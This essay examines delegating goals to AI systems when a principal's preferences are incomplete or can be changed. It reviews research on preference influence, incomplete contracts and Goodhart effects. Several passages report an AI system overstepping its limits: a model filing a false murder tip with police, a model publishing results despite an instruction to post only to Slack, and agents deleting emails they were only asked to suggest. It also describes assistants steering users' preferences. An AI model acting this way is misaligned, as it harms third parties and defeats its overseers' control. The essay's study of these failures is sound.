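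Every participant had a photograph to match, so the target was complete before the conversation began. Other work in this area often assumes a complete target too. *CLEAT* (2026), for instance, also trains assistants to ask clarifying questions and defines success by a goal the user already has. The formula above depends on the same assumption, because if a question changes U, the two terms in the subtraction use different utility functions and their difference no longer measures the question's value.

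*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to help people who have not yet formed a goal. In the paper's example, someone asks for a personal essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. She realises that she wants an essay that is restrained but still revealing only after finding one draft too intimate and the next too distant, so asking her at the start what tone she wanted would not have helped.

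Their training again uses a simulated user, who has a tree of aims running from general to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". She can request only the aims she has discovered. She discovers the next one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows her a draft that contains it, and questions or drafts that come close can also move her towards it. The assistant earns one point for each aim she discovers and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

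Kim and colleagues report that training improved discovery by about 10 per cent and shortened conversations by 32 per cent compared with the best alternatives. Instructions alone had mixed effects. A Llama model told to help users discover their aims mostly asked questions, and its score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent. A Qwen model with the same instruction offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. The simulator partly guarantees this pattern, because its simulated users can't answer open questions about aims they have not discovered. In a separate study, 75 crowdworkers used the assistants for writing tasks, and those with the trained assistant were more satisfied and finished sooner.

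Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model users discovering their aims rather than constructing them. They build each tree from a finished story, article or drawing, so the simulated user's final aim exists from the start and the assistant can't lead her to a different one. A real user might adopt any attractive suggestion. Giving the assistant one point for each aim she adopts would then reward it for getting her to accept its suggestions, whether or not she was already inclined towards them.

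The two human studies show how hard it is to measure success. If participants are given a photograph to match, researchers can check the result against it, but the participants have no goal left to work out. When participants form the goal as they go, researchers have no independent target and must rely partly on participants' satisfaction, which would also rise if the assistant had led them to a goal that was easier to meet.

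### A delegate that gains from an easy goal

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging good habits, and it ends up helping her order fast food. Alice is content with this, but she would have been horrified when she first asked for help. They ask whether the assistant should serve her earlier wishes or her later ones. Much research doesn't raise this question. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers for *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and found that researchers often treat alignment as a static, one-way process.

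A standard model of sequential decisions has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates outcomes. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The next situation, s′, and the next cognitive state, θ′, both depend on the system's action, a:

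T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

An action can therefore change the world and also the standard by which she judges it.

A two-year example, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on the choice of standard. The director's delegate runs a school programme. The director judges it by whether pupils learn to read, and an ordinary year's work scores 5 by that standard. Each year the delegate can put on an expensive presentation that persuades the director to judge the programme by enrolment, which is easier to raise. The same work scores 9 by enrolment. The presentation takes money from the schools, which lowers that year's score by 2 on either standard. The director changes her standard only after that year's assessment, and she goes back to judging by reading after a year without a presentation.

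The delegate could add up the scores using her initial standard throughout, the standard she holds at each assessment, or the standard she holds at the end.

| When the delegate gives the presentation | Initial standard | Current standard each year | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First year only | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Second year only | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both years | 6 | 10 | 14 |

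A delegate that serves her initial standard never gives the presentation. One that serves her current standard gives it in the first year, losing 2 points then but gaining 4 in the second. One that serves her final standard saves it for the second year, so that she judges both years by enrolment when she looks back. In the last two cases, the delegate persuades her even though she would call the presentation a waste of money by either standard. Judged by enrolment throughout, the two years would score 18 without a presentation, 16 with one and 14 with two.

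The incentive grows over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove this for settings with two reward functions, where the system can permanently switch one to the other. If the best long-run average score is higher after the switch than without it, a system that maximises current scores over a long enough period will make the switch. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. The first showing scores -100 points, because Bob doesn't want it, and each later one scores 100, because by then he does. Influencing him therefore raises the total score only from the third step onwards. Making the system plan less far ahead would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which gets attention immediately and reduces trust later.

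Serving the initial standard isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

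Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise engagement count clicks as people make them, so they serve current preferences. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, which is closer to serving final preferences and may help explain why language models flatter their users. The correspondence is loose, and the paper supports it with simple constructed cases, not data on how users change.

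### Accepting only what every standard accepts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals avoids choosing between standards. A policy, π, is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by R_θ. From the acceptable policies, the system then picks one that no other acceptable policy beats. This allows influence, but only if every version of the person considers the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. If an ordinary year counts as inaction in the school example, the rule excludes every presentation, as it should.

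Inaction always passes, because the rule compares each option with inaction, and often no other option passes. Bob's original standard counts showing any conspiracy material as a loss, so the system must do nothing even if he is already a convinced believer asking for more. The rule resembles the earlier one of acting only where the director's admissible completions agree, but it lets more standards rule out an action, including those she doesn't hold and might acquire only because somebody persuaded her.

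We can estimate this effect for the director's budget by supposing, as before, that proposals change health and education in every proportion equally often. If her weight on health could only lie between 0.3 and 0.7, about 38 per cent of proposals would be at least as good as inaction at every possible weight. If a persuasive delegate could move her to any weight from 0 to 1, only the 25 per cent that cut neither health nor education would be. So the easier she is to influence, the fewer proposals her delegate may carry out, even if it does not intend to influence her.

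It can also be hard to say what counts as inaction. If the foundation's money goes back to its donors at the end of the year, a delegate that does nothing has made a large decision. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is difficult to define in practice, and suggest that if inaction is the only acceptable policy, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That advice suits a system that recommends videos better than a delegate whose principal already has to spend the money.

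A better formula won't remove the difficulty because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe good or bad influence. Bob's case looks like manipulation, but if the conspiracy material were replaced with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the same rewards would describe a good teacher. The cases differ in how the change came about and whether it was worth making, which the reward functions don't include.

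### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how they may do so. In the approach they call Constructive Alignment, the state includes the person's preferences, θ, and her beliefs, b. They also separate a system's actions from its interaction design, such as how it frames options, because designers and institutions choose the design and can change it. Four of their five constraints are formal and the fifth is informal:

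- Inner coherence: the system must not cause too much conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back from her preferences at the end, she must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy.
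- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

A delegate could satisfy some of the constraints and still steer the director's goals. It could remove the conflict between her commitment to reading and her wish for quick results by weakening the commitment. Her inner coherence would improve, because the measure of conflict falls whichever side gives way. A delegate could also keep all her beliefs accurate and still influence her by choosing which true things she sees first, as when visiting the clinics before the schools led her to a different weight.

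Bounded influence has a technical flaw. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as

d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀]),

the distance between the average preferences that policy π and the baseline policy π₀ would produce. Suppose the director would keep a weight of 0.5 under the baseline, while the delegate's policy pushes her to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole distribution of outcomes would correct this, and Carroll and colleagues already define influence in that way. Even then, the limit would apply to the size of a change and not its quality, so a persuasive lie and an important lesson could use up the same allowance. Kanwal and Tran concede a related problem, which is that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

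Making an aim specific also conflicts with keeping options open. When the director settles on reading by the age of ten, she rules out some of what "a decent education" allowed. If her delegate tries to preserve every option because it is uncertain, it may keep her from making the choice that would resolve that uncertainty.

The deeper problem is what the system tries to improve within these constraints. Kanwal and Tran reject the idea of fixed preferences for an AI system to satisfy, but their system still tries to improve R*, a person's "true experienced well-being" over a whole course of events. Nobody can observe R* directly, so the system has to estimate it from what the person says and does. R* gives every course of events a number, so the proposal still relies on a complete objective, now based on the person's well-being instead of her preferences.

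This isn't a contradiction, since on a view like Regan's there could be a complete ranking of well-being even where Alice's preferences have gaps. But the proposal contains no argument that the ranking of well-being is complete. R* also includes the satisfaction of preferences, and the system changes those preferences. Alice's contentment with fast food raises R* if her final preferences count, but may lower it if her earlier ones do. So the definition doesn't settle which preferences count, which is the question Carroll and colleagues raised.

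Kanwal and Tran could replace the single target with a set of functions and count something as an improvement only if it scored higher on every function. That would bring them close to the unanimity rule, which they criticise because it would often lead to inaction. Their own system can do more because it assumes one true R*, so dropping that assumption would give up this advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits many incompatible rewards, so the system's estimate of R* would also depend on normative assumptions made by whoever built it.

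### Tests of legitimate influence

If neither the reward functions nor a single measure of well-being can separate good influence from bad, a delegate might look at how the influence happens. But each of the four natural tests for this accepts some bad influence and rejects some good influence.

| Test | Bad influence that passes | Good influence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person agreed beforehand | Bob, already a conspiracy theorist, agrees to see more of the same | A child refuses the piano lessons that she would come to love |
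| She endorses it afterwards | Alice ends up happy with fast food | A smoker quits with help, relapses and wishes nobody had interfered |
| The influence is open | A slot machine displays its odds and still leaves a player craving another game | A friend sets a good example without announcing it |
| She can reverse it | Bob can stop watching at any time but no longer wants to | Someone who learns to read can't choose to unlearn it |

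Openness also helps less when nobody intends the influence. The practitioners who relaxed their standard from "all" to "most" did so in response to a model's outputs. Nobody had planned to change their minds, so the tool's designers had no plan to disclose. The designers could have warned people that seeing outputs tends to change criteria, but that warning wouldn't have shown which changes to resist.

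Combining the tests helps in some cases. Prior consent rules out the assistant that talks Alice out of her diet, because she had asked it to refuse such requests. Later endorsement rules out pushing the would-be poet into a life he comes to hate. But Bob's case passes all four tests if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the process begins. He agrees to more conspiracy material, approves of it afterwards, knows what he is watching and can stop. Any remaining objection has to be to how he came to hold his views or to the views themselves. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Full-Stack Alignment* that attempts to correct preferences for bias or missing information rely on outside judgements about what is good for people, because a list of preferences doesn't show where they came from or why someone holds them.

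Edelman and colleagues want models of value to include those reasons, so that an AI system could tell a change someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. That would help in Alice's case if she had only heard soothing words and never found a reason to care less about her health. It helps less when someone could endorse more than one change on reflection, as with the order of the director's visits.

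The person's own wishes about being influenced could supply some of the missing judgement. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent these wishes directly, because its reward functions score outcomes, not changes from one reward function to another. The director could state them in her instructions, for example by telling her delegate that it may show her anything about the schools but may not try to change her mind about reading.

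She could also change what the delegate gains from the presentation. The delegate gave it only because its score depended on a standard it could alter. If she fixed the standard at the start of a two-year contract, the delegate would do best never to give the presentation, and she could still choose a new standard for the next contract. This protects her only partly, because a delegate that expects to win the next contract may still gain by influencing the standard she chooses then. A fixed standard can also oblige the delegate to pursue something she has good reason to abandon.

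For a principal with a limited task, I think checking for replaced preferences is more useful than any of the four tests. Before the pilot grants begin, the director could write down the comparisons she is sure about, for example that no gain in clinic visits would justify leaving nothing for schools. If she later reversed one of them after working with the delegate, she would have to decide explicitly whether she had learned something or been talked out of her view. She could decide this with someone who had no stake in the answer.

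This check wouldn't detect steering within the range she had left open, where joint work on a goal has most of its effect. To find out how much of the result came from the delegate, she could ask two board members to review the same pilot grants in opposite orders. If they settled on the same aim, the order probably mattered little. If they settled on different aims, she would know that the delegate's choice of order could decide the aim, though she would still have to choose between the two herself.

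## Which failures of passing on an objective can be avoided?

If the two board members settle on different aims, the director can't accuse her delegate of failing to pass on her aim, because she had not yet formed one. Other failures would have been mistakes whatever she wanted. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, we need to know where in the delegation a failure arose and whether it counts as a failure only if she has a complete ranking.

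### Three stages of delegation

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegation to an AI system into three stages: the principal determines her goal, she conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into actions. The paper gives an example of failure at each stage.

- Determining: a developer tells a recommendation system to maximise engagement and is dismayed when it also increases political polarisation. His goal was too narrow.
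- Conveying: a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan.
- Implementing: a developer who wants unbiased hiring removes race from the data used to train a CV-screening system. The system infers race from names and addresses and reproduces the bias.

None of these examples needs a complete objective. The man wanted his brother, and the developer wanted no racial bias, whatever else they had left undecided. Completeness matters mainly at the first stage, which Korinek and Balwit describe as the principal figuring out what her goals are. They acknowledge that her preferences may not be complete, and observe that fully specified goals determine what a person should do, except where there are ties. If the director's goals have a gap, her delegate can still be left with several plans to choose from, even if it understands her perfectly and makes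 no errors.

### What incomplete contracts leave out

Lawyers and economists have long studied agreements that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. A complete contingent contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short. For example, an agreement to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

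Many omissions come from oversight or practical difficulty. The parties to a contract don't think of every circumstance, or they decide that a clause isn't worth writing, or they know that a court couldn't verify compliance with it. Similarly, designers of reward functions overlook side effects, limit the engineering work, and want behaviour that no known training method can produce. People often still have a definite view about the missing case, or would form one as soon as it came up, just as a buyer of peas doesn't want rotten ones even if the contract doesn't mention rot.

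Other omissions are deliberate. When the parties expect to learn more, they may plan to renegotiate later or leave a question to a court that will have better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to missing information, but the same arrangement also suits a principal who has no view yet. The director might leave next year's budget open because she doesn't know what clinics will cost, or because she hasn't decided how much education she would give up for health. New cost figures would help only in the first case.

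Shared norms and courts fill many of the omissions in a contract. In one example, adapted from earlier work on AI safety, an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. A vase later appears in her path, and she walks round it although her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase. The right action also depends on the setting. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, nobody would care about the vase unless the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think nobody could write down all of a community's norms in advance, so they want AI systems to learn to predict what the community would condemn.

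An implied term can state what the director would have said if anyone had asked her. It can also bind her on something she had no view about, which she accepts by signing a contract under rules that supply such terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that when a community has norms about an action, people's preferences depend partly on how they expect others to respond. If so, norms help to create a principal's objective as well as reveal it.

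One of the economic remedies does need a complete objective. When a contract can't cover everything, someone must have authority to decide what it leaves out. Sometimes it is best to "sell the firm" to the agent, who then keeps the profits and so has good reason to decide well. The equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function. If the director has no such function, she can give her delegate the authority to decide but not the standard to decide by.

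### Eight failures

The table sorts the main failures by the stage where they usually arise. A failure is "avoidable" if nothing about the director's objective prevents engineers from avoiding it, even if they don't yet have a reliable method.

| Failure | Stage | If her objective is complete | If it has gaps | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting something every admissible completion values | Determining or conveying | Often avoidable | Often avoidable | Shared norms, questions |
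| Ignoring a clear instruction | Implementing | Avoidable | Avoidable | Training, monitoring, limits on access |
| Optimising a proxy too far | Determining | Avoidable | Avoidable where completions agree | Weaker incentives, early stopping |
| Departing from her "true" ranking inside an apparent gap | Conveying | Avoidable if the delegate can learn the ranking | Cannot occur | Better questions, if there is a ranking |
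| Forcing a ranking where she had none | Determining | Cannot occur | Avoidable | Letting her decline, marking tie-breaks |
| Fixing a provisional goal too early | Determining | Avoidable, at the cost of delay | Avoidable, at the cost of delay | Pilots, review dates |
| The delegate shaping her goal | Determining | Avoidable in principle | Partly avoidable | A record of firm preferences, an independent choice of evidence |
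| Her later disowning a result she endorsed | Any | Partly avoidable | Partly avoidable | Full disclosure at the time |

### Failures on which every completion agrees

Suppose the director's brief covers clinics and schools but not water, and the cheapest site for a clinic would block a village's only well. She has never thought about wells, but every admissible completion of her objective ranks this site below one that costs slightly more and leaves the well open. Her delegate can recognize the problem by applying an ordinary norm or asking her, without needing a weight for health against education.

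She can't prevent every omission of this kind, because nobody can list every relevant feature of the world in advance. This is part of why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "largely unavoidable". But a delegate that inspects the site can notice the well even though the person who wrote the brief could not, so the plan can still account for it.

Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports a more serious omission. An AI model sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police attributed to an automated testing process. The model's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but they did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The gap was in the instructions, since it is hard to believe that their writers had no settled preference about inventing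 evidence in a murder case.

A delegate can also fail when the instruction is explicit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's rules asked entrants to publish their results, so the model did, bypassing restrictions meant to prevent this. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, though that is a short period and the company is assessing its own system.

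The operator's phrase "only to Slack" expresses a firm preference about what the model may do, and an admissible completion of the operator's preferences has to agree with every firm preference. Publication was therefore a failure on every admissible completion, however highly it values the model's method. If completions ranked only scientific results, some might favour publication, since other entrants saw the method and used it in record-breaking submissions. The benchmark's conflicting rules didn't create a gap in the operator's preferences, because they came from someone else.

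*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats exceeding one's authority as a failure, whatever the consequences. In one example, Emily asks an AI agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes some without waiting for her answer. This is a failure even though she loses only promotional messages, because she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each of which an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. They tested four models on these tasks, with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software.

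Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The tasks were meant to tempt them, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary use. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort, 19.1 per cent at high effort). Agents also overstepped about as often when no direct harm followed (20.8 per cent) as when it did (17.9 per cent), so a test for harm alone would miss many of these failures. In a separate report quoted in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for someone's permission.

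The rate was 14.0 per cent when agents consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6 per cent when they didn't. Asking may have helped, or the agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that frequent questions aren't a reliable sign of a well-aligned system, because a strategic system could ask when little is at stake and act alone when its aims differ from the principal's. The director would learn more from checking whether her delegate asked before making the decisions she had reserved for herself.

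Maximising a proxy can also leave the principal worse off on every completion of her objective, as maximising health alone did for the director on every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Economists have a remedy that doesn't require a better measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, it may be best to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. A teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on test scores. Similarly, the director could make less of her delegate's score depend on clinic visits, even though she can count them exactly.

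If the director's objective were complete, this incentive would have a best strength, though she might not know it. When the objective has gaps, the best strength may depend on how they are filled. She can rule out any strength that would be too high however they are filled, but she has to choose among the rest. In a comment on the post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Manheim called Goodhart failures from under-specified goals "fundamentally impossible", apparently meaning impossible to fix. That is right if fixing them means finding the one correct place to stop. But it is too pessimistic about a plan that leaves nothing for schools, because the director can rule that plan out with the preferences she already has.

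### Failures that depend on whether a ranking exists

Suppose the delegate funds the health plan and a critic says that this departed from the director's true preferences. If the director ranks the education plan higher, the critic is right, and better questions might have prevented the mistake. If she has no ranking of the two plans, the critic is wrong, because there was no preference to depart from. The critic could still object to the procedure the delegate used to choose between them.

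The opposite mistake is to record a ranking she didn't have. Suppose a form makes her choose between the plans, and she ticks health. In the illustrative scores used earlier, the health plan scores five points higher than the education plan on health and five points lower on education. A delegate that assumes she has a single utility function and chose without error will infer that her weight on health is at least one half. It will then treat every later swap of one point of education for one point of health as acceptable to her. It could keep moving money out of schools without asking her again, for as long as such swaps were available.

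If she had a complete ranking, her answer would be evidence about it even if she sometimes made mistakes. If her ranking has a gap, the delegate can avoid the error by letting her answer that she can't rank the plans. When the budget still requires a choice, the delegate can record her tick as a tie-break for this year only.

Trying to prevent one of these mistakes can cause the other. A designer who worries about missing the true ranking will ask more questions and insist on answers, which adds rankings the director never had. A designer who worries about inventing rankings may accept "I can't rank them" too quickly and miss a view the director would have found with a little thought. The small-improvement test reduces both risks but can't remove them, because it doesn't distinguish a gap in the director's rankings from a ranking she hasn't discovered yet.

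### Failures that appear later

The director may fix a provisional aim before she has learned enough. Suppose she has a complete objective but doesn't yet know whether it favours reading or school completion. If she commits the whole budget to reading now, the result is worth 10 to her if reading is the better aim and 4 if it isn't. If she runs a pilot for a year, she will find out which aim is better, but the delay reduces the final value to 9. When p is the probability that reading is the better aim, committing now is worth

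10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

on average, so the pilot is the better choice if p is below 5/6. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar trade-off for developers, who can release an AI system now or wait until they know enough to design a better reward.

If neither aim is better by her present preferences, there is no such probability to estimate. The pilot may help her form a preference, but its value will depend on which preference she forms. She can still avoid a long commitment by making short grants with review dates.

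Changing a contract later can be expensive because the original terms set the starting point for renegotiation. A school with a five-year promise, for example, can demand compensation before it accepts a new aim. So when the director writes the provisional goal into the agreement, she should also decide how she could leave the agreement. If she sets review dates in advance, she can revise the aim and still keep some of the protection that a fixed standard gives against the delegate's influence.

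Korinek and Balwit's stages run from the principal to the agent, and none of them covers the agent changing what the principal wants. If the director began with a complete objective, she could in principle avoid this influence by holding the delegate to that objective and comparing any later ranking with it. If her objective had gaps, some influence is unavoidable, because somebody has to choose the order in which she sees the evidence. She can record her firm preferences and let someone other than the delegate choose that order, but neither step will show whether a change in her preferences within a gap was a good one.

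She may also reject a result she once approved. Suppose she approves the education plan in March and wishes in November that she had funded clinics. If the delegate knew in March that the new schools would have no teachers, it could have avoided the failure by telling her, whether or not her objective was complete. But she may have known all the relevant facts and come to care more about health after visiting some clinics. If she had a complete ranking that hasn't changed, at least one of her judgments was mistaken. If her ranking had a gap in March, both may have been reasonable, and no delegate could have guaranteed a plan she would approve of at both times.

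Even a complete objective wouldn't rule out regret, because complete preferences can change. Writing down in March what she knew and what she had left open would help her tell later whether the delegate had misled her or she had changed her mind.

### Is misspecification inevitable?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can never give a general-purpose AI system exactly the goal they intend, and so need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise such systems. Only part of this argument depends on there being a true goal.

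Their first ground is that training doesn't fully achieve even the stated objective. Let L be the loss that training is supposed to minimise over all the situations a system will meet. The gap between the trained system and the best possible one is then

L(trained) − L(best) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the best system. Estimation error arises because training uses a limited sample of situations, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best model available. None of the three can be negative, and in practice all are above zero.

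This holds whatever the director wants, because it is a comparison between a system and the formula it was trained on. But it doesn't show that the shortfall matters, since an image classifier that occasionally mistakes a beetle for a leaf also fails to minimise its loss.

The second reason Maier and colleagues give is misspecification. They define a developer's true goal as a function that scores every possible system. They argue that the stated objective can't equal this goal because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases implicit. But they also say that such a coherent function rarely exists even for one person, and if it doesn't exist, there is no true goal for the stated objective to differ from.

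The claim can be restated without G by calling a stated objective misspecified if it contradicts one of the principal's firm preferences. Some contradictions are still very likely in practice, because nobody can write down everything the director firmly prefers about wells, teachers and murder investigations. Gaps in her preferences don't add to these contradictions, because a formula that only fills gaps contradicts nothing she prefers.

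The third ground is a set of mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about what happens when optimisation selects only systems with very high values of M. The outcome depends on the difference between the proxy and the goal,

ξ = M − G.

Further optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common in G than in ξ, but becomes useless and then harmful if they are sufficiently more common in ξ. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because such systems can go wrong in many ways that the proxy doesn't measure.

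These results can't be applied without some G, but an observer could apply them to each admissible completion in turn. A simpler calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the verdicts could come out. Suppose that among the plans with the highest health scores, each extra unit of health costs c units of education. If health has weight w, one more unit of health changes the value of the plan by

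w − c(1 − w).

For weights from 0.3 to 0.7, pushing health further is always harmful when c = 3 and always useful when c = 0.4. When c = 1, it is useful for weights above one half and harmful for weights below it, and the director's objective doesn't determine whether it is useful or harmful.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the point where optimisation turns harmful, because nobody can express G mathematically. In this example, the delegate could find a safe region by measuring c and stopping before any admissible weight gave a loss. That works only if the delegate can measure what it is giving up, which is much easier with two public services than with everything a general-purpose system might affect. Their conclusion is more convincing for such systems, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be, because developers who know nothing about where the harm begins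 can't tell whether a proposed limit comes before that point.

Maier and colleagues also write that without a valid framework of expected utility, any approach based purely on maximisation is "ultimately bound to fail". That claim is too strong if failing means leaving the principal worse off. In the earlier proxy example, a delegate that maximises one well-chosen completion can leave the director better off on every admissible weight. The delegate fails only to match a complete goal, which Maier and colleagues doubt that people have.

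### Does indeterminacy excuse the developer?

If there is no fact about what a user wanted, no one can show that the product gave her the wrong thing. A developer might use this as a defence, but it works only where the user had no preference, and the developer would need evidence of that. Failing to find out what the director wanted isn't evidence that she had no preference, and it would be suspicious if the developer claimed she had none only after something went wrong.

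Korinek and Balwit, discussing society as a whole, show how to judge a system against incomplete preferences. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. A system is socially misaligned if it chooses against the rankings people generally share. Where they disagree, governance may need to settle the matter, or people may agree to leave the choice to the operator. In the director's case, leaving the budget unspent or choosing a plan with nothing for schools would be a failure by this standard, but choosing either the health plan or the education plan would not.

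The standard is easier to meet for larger groups, since they agree on less. A developer could exploit this by judging the director's delegate against only what all the developer's users agree on. Hardly any of them will have a view about her clinics, so almost any budget would pass. Her own firm preferences have to count when the delegate is spending her foundation's money.

Gaps in the director's objective don't entitle the delegate to harm other people either. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who maximises engagement, learns that this is increasing polarisation and carries on. His system does what he wants, so the failure lies in its effects on everyone else. Similarly, if the director has no preference between two contractors, the foundation's neighbours may still strongly and reasonably object to one of them.

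Some gaps also exist because they benefit one of the parties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list cases where someone who knows about a missing contingency keeps quiet, because raising it would reveal information worth more as a secret. They doubt that this carries over easily to AI, since machines don't bargain over their reward functions. But companies that sell AI systems do negotiate with customers. If a company knows that its agent tends to favour certain suppliers and doesn't ask the director for a rule about ties, it can't later blame the result on her indecision.

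If the director really had no ranking of the plans, the developer isn't to blame for failing to discover one. But something other than her preferences then decided between the plans, such as a default weight, a tie-breaking rule or the order in which the delegate showed her the evidence. Whoever chose that weight, rule or order, knowing it would settle cases she had left open, is responsible for the choice. The developer bears more responsibility in such cases than when a system follows a ranking the director supplied.
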